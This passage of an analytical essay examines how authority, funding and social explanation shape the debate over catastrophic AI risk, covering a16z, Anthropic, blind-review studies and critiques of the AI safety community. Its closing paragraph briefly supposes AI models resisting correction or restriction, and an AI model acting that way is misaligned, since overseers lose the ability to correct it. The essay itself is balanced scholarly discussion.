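Investors can fairly reply that a16z's advocacy is not science and should not be held to the standards of a journal. Nobody expects lobbyists to present the other side's case or campaigners to say what would falsify their claims. But a16z should still correct its factual errors, because it asks for deference as an expert and offers its expertise as a reason to believe it. Its letter to Wiener claimed "keen insight" into AI because of its investments and its work with founders. Its statement about black boxes was also a factual claim about the state of a science, made to people deciding whether to regulate it.

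They can also reply that companies warning about AI profit from the warnings. Regulation can protect large companies, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that startups cannot. Andreessen gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain the largest banks, and says that those banks are now much larger. People worried about AI sometimes accept this argument. In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, a host who takes AI risk seriously questioned Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, and agreed that SB 813, a California proposal, might favour incumbents by making legal protection too expensive for small companies. He planned to raise the problem with people he knew.

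The Bootleggers and Baptists argument shows that a safety law could be badly designed, but not that the danger is imaginary. Andreessen himself says that Bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". Companies can profit from weak rules as well as strict ones, so the theory supports neither side.

Finally, a financial interest does not refute an argument. This is true, and it is why Andreessen's premises deserve answers. But an interest does affect how much an outsider should learn from the mere fact that someone dismisses the risk. Suppose an investor would dismiss it with probability 0.95 if it were small and 0.90 if it were serious. An outsider who began with a 10 per cent estimate that the risk is serious should lower it only to

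(0.1 × 0.90) / (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.09 / 0.945 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to a company whose business benefits from warning people.

### Anthropic under the same checks

Anthropic, which warns that AI could be catastrophic, has an obvious commercial interest because it sells some of the most capable AI models. Its executives are among the backers of Public First Action, which spent more than $3 million supporting Bores. The former venture capitalist who criticised Leading the Future opposed this spending too. At Anthropic's request, legislators also changed SB 1047 so that the state could sue only once serious harm had occurred or was imminent, which Brookings says significantly weakened the bill. This suggests that Anthropic, like a16z, wanted to limit its legal exposure, and it is hard to reconcile with the theory that companies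 warn about AI to get strict rules.

The company does better on precision and correction. Its reports on the 2026 break-ins make specific claims that other researchers can examine, and it publicly withdrew part of its first explanation. a16z has not made a comparable correction to its statement about black boxes.

Critics have only partial access to Anthropic's evidence. METR is to investigate the break-ins independently, but Anthropic redacted important evidence from METR's earlier report on its research. Unlike the AI Futures Project, Anthropic is not known to publish regular scores of its forecasts, even though many of its warnings depend on how quickly it expects AI to improve.

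## Whose criticism counts in machine learning

Companies such as Anthropic can decide which critics see their evidence, and researchers similarly decide whose objections deserve a reply. Tempered equality of intellectual authority requires them to choose by competence and arguments rather than rank, so it matters where a person's authority comes from.

### Earned and borrowed authority

People earn authority on a question by being competent on it, but they can also borrow authority from their success on other questions. Linus Pauling, for example, had earned his authority on chemical bonds, and his authority on vitamin C was borrowed from that success.

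Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, so it cannot show which of them is right about catastrophic risk. Anyone who cites LeCun's award against the warnings also has to count Hinton's and Bengio's in support of them, and a two-to-one majority among prizewinners would not settle the question either.

It is more useful to consider each of their claims separately. When Hinton says that copies of a digital model can share everything they learn, he is talking about how networks work, a subject on which he has earned his authority. The same is largely true when LeCun says that language models lack something essential, although this is also a forecast about what other researchers will achieve. But LeCun's claim that people would not be stupid enough to deploy an untested system is about how companies behave under competition. He has some relevant experience from his years as an executive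 at Meta, but very little from his research on neural networks. Similarly, Bengio says that treaties take a long time to negotiate, but a specialist in arms control would know more about that than he does.

People can earn authority on a new question by working on it and exposing their work to criticism. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the reviewers of its 2026 edition included Meta, Microsoft, the Royal Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which do not all share his interests or priorities. LeCun's technical design for safe AI also counts as work on the question, although he still has not replied to Byrnes's criticism of it.

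A reader can detect borrowed authority by asking whether an argument would be as convincing without the speaker's name. Conferences run a similar test when they hide authors' names from reviewers, which has let researchers measure how much names matter.

### What reviewers do when they see the names

The best-known computer science experiment on blind review took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report it in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*. They randomly divided nearly 2,000 reviewers into a single-blind group, which saw the authors' names and institutions, and a double-blind group, which did not. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

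Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind scores to estimate each paper's quality, then checked whether the single-blind reviewers favoured certain authors more than quality would predict. Having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, and having an author from one of the top 50 universities multiplied them by 1.58. Having an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10, which would raise a 20 per cent chance of a favourable review to about 34 per cent.

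The experiment may exaggerate the effect of prestige. Two double-blind reviewers' quality scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so the scores were a rough measure of quality. If famous authors also tend to write better papers, some of the quality those scores missed would look like an effect of fame. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names preferred papers from top institutions, so the two groups chose their papers differently. *The role of author identities in peer review* mentions that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. Tomkins and Heavlin work for Google, but Google is unlikely to have wanted a finding that reviewers favour its papers.

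*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, the longer version of Tomkins and colleagues' study, describes an earlier experiment with a different result. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about as well under either system, while those at middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were.

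### How far hiding the names works

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all use double-blind review, but they also let authors post papers online before the decision. In an anonymous survey of ICML 2021 reviewers by Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), more than a third of respondents said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Reviewers had also come across preprints before being asked to review them, about 11 per cent of the time for those from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7 per cent for the rest.

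In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) examined 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were close to the acceptance threshold, where area chairs have the most discretion. Among papers with equal scores, area chairs were slightly less likely to accept those without an author from a top-25 institution. The gap was 3.4 percentage points for papers already available as preprints and 0.2 points for the others. The overall gap for those years was not statistically significant under a strict test, but a 2.8-point gap among borderline papers at ICLR 2026 was significant under the same test.

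This does not prove bias, because area chairs may notice strengths that the scores miss. If they held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, the papers they accepted from those authors should have turned out better than the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this, and those papers received fewer citations. But researchers at famous institutions attract citations more easily, so this result does not rule out bias either. Area chairs may be treating a famous institution as a sign of quality. Even if that sign is accurate on average, relying on it means judging the authors rather than the paper, which double-blind review is supposed to prevent.

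Hiding authors' names from reviewers has had mixed results in general. *Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (Information Matters, 2022) reports that it reduced prestige bias less than researchers had hoped, and that reviewers disagreed more when they did not know who the authors were. This suggests that some of the agreement under single-blind review came from the authors' reputations.

Prestige has a small effect at ICLR compared with chance, and none of these studies covered papers about catastrophic risk. But most of the argument over that risk takes place in interviews, open letters and talks, where everyone knows who is speaking and nothing limits the influence of fame.

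### Industry's share of the field

Prestige in machine learning is also increasingly tied to companies. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that industry was taking the lead in basic AI research, and Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out. Almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Industry's image-recognition models in 2021 were on average 29 times bigger than those built in universities.

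The newer figures are mixed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities produced one on their own. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. But the movement of talent into industry seems to have stopped growing. About 63 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024, and Stanford HAI found that all of the growth in the number of new PhDs since 2022 had gone to academia.

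Company-funded papers also attract more attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Companies may fund better work, or work that needs expensive computers. The share of papers acknowledging industry funding fell from 11 per cent in 2020 to only 9 per cent in 2022, though many more have an author who works for a company.

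This concentration affects critics because they often need something only a company can provide. Carlini and colleagues could refute the prizewinning privacy paper because they could run its tests themselves, but an outsider who doubts a company's claim about an unreleased model usually has to ask that company for access.

### How funding could discourage criticism

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding could be established, 77 (52 per cent) had received money directly from large technology companies. The funding of another 118 was unknown, so the 77 were 29 per cent of all the professors. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 58 per cent of those with known funding had received such money. The paper describes this as a majority of AI ethics faculty,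 but the share is 39 per cent when those with unknown funding are included. It also found that 10 of 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with past or present financial ties to these companies.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies' funding with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect and that they cannot show any intention to manipulate, but they argue that funding can distort research anyway. Suppose a professor has two project ideas, one of which might produce results that embarrass a likely sponsor. She has students to pay, so she seeks funding for the other. Nobody has rejected or censored anything, and there is no record of the criticism she might have made.

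Something similar can happen inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers who expected trouble wondered whether a project was worth their time. He also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This account comes from one anonymous person, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a great deal of AI safety research.

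Company money does not always favour people who dismiss catastrophic risk. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that corporate research focuses more on alignment and testing before release than on problems such as bias after release. Industry funding may therefore have helped some researchers who worry about catastrophe while doing less for those who study present harms. Employees of a company that warns about AI might also hesitate to call the warnings exaggerated.

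Financial ties show only that funding could have an effect. The cancer drug studies that Goldman cites are stronger evidence, because they compare the conclusions of research with and without company sponsorship. In AI, someone could compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, to see whether the winners later published less criticism of the company or its views on risk. No such comparison is known to exist for opinions about catastrophic AI risk. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests registering studies before they begin, which would reveal how much industry research is never published. It also finds that researchers differ in whether they disclose past funding and special access to data.

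### Who has paid for raising concerns

David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, compared the attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A young researcher who expected this reaction had a good reason to choose another subject, whatever they thought of the arguments.

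Critics of AI's present harms have also suffered for their criticism. Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's research on the ethics of AI. She had earned authority on the subject with work such as a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini, which showed that commercial face analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2020 she wrote a paper with Emily Bender and others about the dangers of large language models, including their environmental impact and the prejudices they learn from their training data. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and on what grounds, and said that she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google ended her employment immediately. The company said that it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru says that it fired her.

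Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient. He was at least criticizing the paper and not Gebru. But she had no fair way to answer it, because the people judging the paper were anonymous and worked for a company with an interest in the outcome. The paper later passed peer review at a conference on fairness and accountability, which shows that independent reviewers found it worth publishing, though not that all its claims were right.

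#### Signs that the stigma has lessened

Alignment research now has much higher standing. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a leading training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. In November 2026, *Whose Safety?* said that the "institutionally dominant" definition of AI safety in leading developers' safety frameworks centred on advanced models and misalignment.

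Some distrust remains on both sides. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected that the AI safety community is prejudiced against traditional academia because it thinks much of the good research comes from elsewhere.

Popularity also doesn't show that critics got a fair hearing. Students may choose alignment because it offers jobs, and a company can adopt a definition of safety without answering its critics. If researchers who study present harms now find it harder to get attention, the field is neglecting different critics than before but is no more open to criticism.

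### Telling exclusion from fair rejection

A skeptic can reply that alignment researchers had low standing because much of their early work was weak. This has some support, since Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong, such as that AI systems will be rational agents, led some established researchers to conclude that people there were on "mount stupid", knowing little but very confident. Tempered equality allows a community to give less weight to people whose work is poor.

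It also matters whether the critics submitted their work. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish at machine learning conferences, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Reviewers cannot have unfairly rejected papers they never received, although researchers may also stay away because they expect a hostile reception.

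A community should reject work only for reasons that concern the argument, and it should apply the same standard to work it likes. Google's complaint about missing references would look fairer if the company had been equally strict with papers that praised large language models. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", which suggests it was not equally strict.

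The argument from instrumental convergence has changed little since Bostrom and others set it out more than a decade ago, but researchers take it more seriously now that Hinton and Bengio have endorsed it. If the community had rejected it because of a flaw, someone should be able to name the flaw and say how it was repaired. Hinton and Bengio's rank is one possible explanation for the change in attitude. Another is that AI has improved enormously. This progress makes an argument about very capable machines more relevant, and it persuaded Hinton and Bengio themselves.

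An experiment like the one at WSDM could help separate these explanations. Machine learning researchers would all assess the same short argument for catastrophic risk, but some would see Hinton's name on it, some the name of an unknown forum writer, and some no name at all. Another group would assess an argument against the risk, with LeCun's name on some copies. If the ratings depended heavily on the names, researchers would be relying on the authors' authority. Nobody is known to have run this experiment.

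## Whether critics of AI risk communities apply the same tests to both sides

When researchers take an argument more seriously because Hinton endorses it, their belief has a social explanation. Critics of the people who warn about AI offer many such explanations. They suggest that rich donors, student groups, online forums and a shared philosophy do more than the evidence to explain why so many people expect a catastrophe.

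Asymmetric scrutiny means explaining one side's beliefs by its funding, networks and culture while explaining the other side's by the evidence. For example, a critic might say that one researcher fears AI because a safety charity pays her salary, and that another researcher, at an AI company, is calm because he has looked at the facts. Both statements could be true, but the critic has looked for a social cause in only one case.

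### Bloor's symmetry principle

The sociologist David Bloor argued in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery* that true and false beliefs should be explained by the same types of cause. Historians had tended to explain false beliefs by prejudice or politics and true beliefs by evidence. Under Bloor's symmetry principle, a historian who asks how religion influenced the astronomers who denied that the Earth moves should also ask what influenced those who accepted it. Bloor added that sociologists must be willing to have their own beliefs explained in the same way.

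The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that good reasons are sometimes enough to explain a belief. If a mathematician accepts a theorem because she has checked the proof, a sociologist may have nothing left to explain. Laudan's objection is reasonable when everyone agrees which side has the good reasons, but in an open dispute each side thinks it does. The symmetry principle is therefore useful for studying the argument over AI, even for people who reject Bloor's wider views about knowledge.

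A social explanation of a belief does not refute it. Smoking causes cancer even if someone believes it does only because a teacher said so. The explanation only makes the belief weaker evidence, as it does with an investor's dismissal of AI risk. If a donor's money would lead a researcher to warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, her warning should neither raise nor lower an outsider's estimate of the risk.

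### What the social critiques claim

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published one of the most detailed critiques of the AI safety community in 2024, in *First Monday*. They describe how AI safety grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They argue that people drawn to these ideas now form a single community, and that its ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a computer science student might join a reading group, take a job at an AI company, and then learn about safety research from the community's own forums. They examine the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They also note how much money the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed to these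 causes in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt.

Outsiders benefit from knowing how a community chooses its members and topics. But Ahmed and colleagues say they will not examine parallel communities in depth, so they have no comparison group. Machine learning also has recruiters, online discussions, confident forecasts and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues use the idea of an epistemic culture as their framework. That idea is best known from Karin Knorr Cetina's comparison of particle physics with molecular biology, and having such a culture did not discredit either science.

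Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a harsher critique in the same journal that year. They coined the term TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements with overlapping hopes for how technology could change humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their charge that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, that people in the movement still hold many of the same discriminatory attitudes, and that they use the language of safety to evade accountability.

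The evidence is mainly intellectual history and funding. Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* lists the investors Andreessen and Peter Thiel alongside people who fund AI safety. Gebru and Torres therefore criticise some prominent skeptics as well as the people who warn of catastrophe, which makes their critique less one-sided than it may seem. But a label that covers both groups cannot explain why they disagree about extinction. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all, since the beliefs it groups together are only loosely connected.

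An idea's origins are also weak evidence against it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed correlation and regression, statistical methods that machine learning researchers on every side of this dispute use. His motives are a good reason to watch for prejudice in how people apply them, but the mathematics is still correct.

#### A test of truth, sincerity and legitimacy

Westerstrand and colleagues apply a theory by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to the argument that AGI poses an existential threat. According to the theory, people who want to reach an understanding, and not just get their way, implicitly claim that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is legitimate under shared norms. Westerstrand and colleagues conclude that the argument at least partly fails each of these three tests.

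They argue against its truth on philosophical grounds, claiming that intelligence depends on a living body and a shared social world, so computation alone cannot produce it. This argument is directly about AI, so it needs no comparison group. But like Andreessen's claim that AI is not alive, it does not settle how much harm a machine could do without a mind.

The critics question the sincerity of some who warn about AI. They point out that Sam Altman warned of extinction while leading OpenAI, and that Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause while apparently investing in his own AI company. They also question the British government, which warned about superintelligence while trying to make the country an "AI superpower". They admit that they cannot know what these speakers really believed and that they analysed only some of the public statements. But they do not question the sincerity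 of anyone who dismisses the threat. LeCun called the threat ridiculous while working for Meta, which was also building AI. We can learn little about either his sincerity or Altman's from their companies' interests.

On legitimacy, they object that the argument relies on Western ideas of individual freedom and on the longtermist goal of maximising future welfare. But a person can worry about extinction without being a longtermist, since everyone alive today would die too.

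#### AlgorithmWatch's position paper

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights. They say AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and they criticise both extreme optimists and extreme pessimists. They complain that longtermists and effective altruists treat AGI as inevitable, present guesses as precise probabilities, and make a contested moral theory look neutral.

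The complaint about precision is partly justified. If someone multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by the value of nearly endless future generations, the result outweighs any present concern. But Loi and colleagues do not hold their own argument to the same standard. They say that human rights violations could erode democracy, prevent cooperation and leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI. They give no estimate for either route, although they acknowledge that their argument needs more empirical research.

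Loi and colleagues also say that longtermist ideas have too much money and influence. By their account, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the fellowship gave access to Heinrich, but not that it changed what he did. Loi and colleagues do not count the money or the lobbyists of technology companies. The $336 million is about 1 per cent of the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in one year. The comparison is rough, because much of that investment paid for products rather than persuasion, but readers need some such figure to judge whether $336 million is a lot.

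Bareis and colleagues offer a checklist for judging claims about existential risk. One item is whether authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. This question would be just as useful for judging someone who says there is nothing to worry about.

### The same charges put to three communities

The table applies four of the critics' charges to the communities that warn of catastrophe, to mainstream machine learning and to skeptics.

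| Charge | AI risk communities | Mainstream machine learning | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated funding | One foundation, Coefficient Giving, funds a great deal of safety research | Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 | Two investors gave $25 million each to the super PAC network Leading the Future |
| Insularity | Safety researchers mostly write papers with one another | 63 per cent of Field's respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence | Andreessen's manifesto cited 56 allies and no opponents |
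| Unreviewed claims | *Superintelligence* is a book and *AI 2027* a web publication | Reviewers judge technical papers, not their authors' opinions about extinction | Six of the ten dismissals compared earlier had no peer review |
| Interested speakers | Anthropic sells the technology it warns about, and safety researchers' jobs depend on concern | Researchers' careers depend on continued progress in AI | a16z had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, and LeCun founded one |

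All four charges apply to some extent to every community, so none of them is a reason to discount only the warnings. The table does not show that the communities are equally bad, because its examples differ in kind and one investor's behaviour is weak evidence about a linguist who doubts the risk.

Insularity is the only charge that anyone has measured the same way on two sides. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with others in ethics.

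Safety looks slightly more insular on this measure, but the ranking depends on the method. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the figures rose to 80.2 per cent for safety and 82.4 per cent for ethics. When they counted links between papers that shared an author, the figures were 46.5 per cent for safety and 61.6 per cent for ethics. They compared their results with randomised networks but not with other specialties, so nobody can tell from these figures whether either group is more insular than, for example, computer vision researchers. They also left out preprints, which matter a great deal in AI safety. Many academic critics are both ethics researchers and skeptics, but the two groups are not the same.

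The charge about unreviewed claims applies more strongly to AI safety. To map AI ethics and AI safety in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took 1,770 ethics papers from two peer-reviewed conferences devoted to the subject. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Transformer reports that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, losing some of its strengths along with its burdens. Machine learning researchers also rely heavily on preprints, but they have large conferences where reviewers eventually assess much of the work.

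### Whether unequal scrutiny can be fair

Critics have several reasonable defences for concentrating on the people who warn of catastrophe.

#### Costly policies need more support

Someone who wants to halt AI development is asking people to give up possible medicines, jobs and profits, and owes them a good argument. Loi and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that existential risk from AI has no reference class. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned, but there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence to count. Even some people who worry about AI accept that governments should be slow to act on speculative arguments, because officials who relaxed their standards of evidence might also ban vaccines.

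But this defence concerns policy and does not show that the risk is small. If the lack of a reference class makes an estimate of 5 per cent unreliable, it also makes an estimate of 0.1 per cent unreliable.

Building a dangerous technology also puts people at risk without their consent. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that the burden of proof lies with AI developers, as it does with the makers of any other product. The burden as he describes it may be impossible to meet, since he compares proving an advanced AI system safe to proving that a pit bull is safe for everyone. Requiring such a proof would amount to a ban, which he would then have to justify.

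It is more reasonable to ask all parties to justify what they want to impose on others. A company that wants to release a powerful model should show that the risk is acceptably low, and a campaigner who wants a moratorium should show that it would do more good than harm. A campaigner who wants only mandatory safety tests has less to justify.

#### Critics may choose their subject

Researchers don't have to study every community at once, and Ahmed and colleagues were open about the limits of their work. Others can supply the comparison. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the *First Monday* special issue on AI and power. Burrell and Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" also seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Longino treats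 objectivity as a property of communities, so a one-sided paper does little harm if others in the field examine the other side.

Some conclusions need a comparison. If a doctor finds that 70 per cent of patients with a disease drink coffee, she can't tell whether coffee plays a role in causing it until she knows how many healthy people drink it. A critic can describe how donors shape AI safety without studying anyone else, but to conclude that outsiders should trust AI safety researchers less than their opponents, the critic has to show that donors and employers shape the opponents' views less.

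#### Influence over governments

Powerful groups deserve more scrutiny, and people worried about extinction from AI had considerable influence in 2023. According to Westerstrand and colleagues, the British government quietly disbanded its advisory board on AI ethics that September. It had also set up a task force, led by a technology investor, that recruited researchers from organisations such as the Center for AI Safety.

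However, critics should change whom they scrutinise as influence shifts. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal organisation critical of effective altruism, describes a backlash. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, but the early 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit and put less emphasis on risk. Loi and colleagues say that longtermism and effective altruism fit well with the politics of the current US administration. This is hard to reconcile with the appointment of David Sacks, who as the White House's AI czar endorsed Andreessen's attack on the previous administration's AI policy. Critics who justify their choice of subject by its influence now have good reason to study venture capitalists as well.

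### Yampolskiy's comparison with science denial

Some people who warn about AI make the opposite mistake and attribute doubt about the risk to ignorance, bias and money. Yampolskiy compares skeptics to climate change deniers, and the AI industry to the tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe. He defines AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, a definition he adapted from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. The definition also covers people who accept the risk but fail to act on it.

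Yampolskiy is more careful about superintelligence. He calls doubt about it skepticism rather than denial, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system. He also describes skeptics as intelligent and ethical, and credits earlier skeptics with correcting AI researchers' excessive optimism.

The comparison still has a serious flaw, because the consensus he appeals to is largely that of AI safety researchers, most of whom chose the field because they were already worried. Climate scientists' consensus rests on measurements and tested physics, and people can become climate scientists without already believing the planet is warming dangerously. Readers of the preprint noticed this selection effect. They also noticed that he appeals to this consensus while dismissing other researchers' majority view on the grounds that facts are not subject to a vote. They objected, too,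 that he multiplies a tiny probability by the "infinite value of the Universe", which would justify almost any precaution against almost anything.

Yampolskiy writes that it is "difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Two years later, the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration spent weeks on the arguments and remained unconvinced. Yampolskiy's main remedy for skepticism is education, but he also passes on suggestions for countering misinformation, such as creating "reputation costs" for those who spread it. Such penalties may be fair for misinformation, but tempered equality of intellectual authority requires a community to answer qualified critics, and penalizing disagreement would discourage them from speaking.

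He does apply one of his own tests to himself. He says that AI researchers have a financial interest in denying the risk, then acknowledges that he would benefit if AI safety flourished. He also suggests that, because both sides are biased, juries of scientists from outside the field could assess the evidence for particular claims. These juries would examine both sides' claims in the same way, as Bloor's principle requires of sociologists.

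### Who studies the skeptics

Several other studies of skeptics come from people with ties to AI safety. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* has a co-author who works at the Future of Life Institute, Field did his survey through a safety fellowship, and AI Impacts has links to the safety community. Yudkowsky and Soares, who documented a16z's false claim about black boxes, are among the best-known people warning of extinction from AI.

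If a technology company's money is a reason to check a professor's conclusions, these affiliations are a reason to check these studies too. Some hold up well. For example, Field published a result that did not fit his own explanation, and Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence against a16z is mostly public statements that anyone can look up.

Affiliation may affect which questions people ask. Researchers worried about AI ask why others are not, while critics of AI safety ask why people in the field are so worried. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how this can turn into what they call radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side. Some critics attribute bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, while some safety advocates dismiss ethics research as not technical or important enough. Newcomers then find it hard to separate the arguments from the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh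 recommend that the two fields work on shared problems, such as transparency, while being clear about where they disagree.

### Why skeptics' failures do not make the risk larger

A person accused of something may reply that the accuser does it too, which philosophers call *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". This reply can expose a double standard, but it does not answer the accusation. If AI safety researchers publish too few of their arguments in peer-reviewed journals, that is still a problem when Andreessen publishes none of his.

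Skeptics' failures also reveal very little about AI. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10 per cent estimate of serious risk and lowers it to 2.7 per cent after hearing from a skeptic who seems well informed. The outsider then learns that the skeptic had never examined the arguments and would have dismissed the risk whatever the truth. The outsider should return to 10 per cent, as if the skeptic had said nothing, but go no higher.

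If many capable people had searched hard for a flaw in the case for catastrophic risk and found none, that would be some evidence that the case was sound. But a skeptic who ignores an argument has not searched for its flaws. To raise the estimate above 10 per cent, the outsider would need evidence about AI itself, such as how models behave when people try to correct or restrict them.
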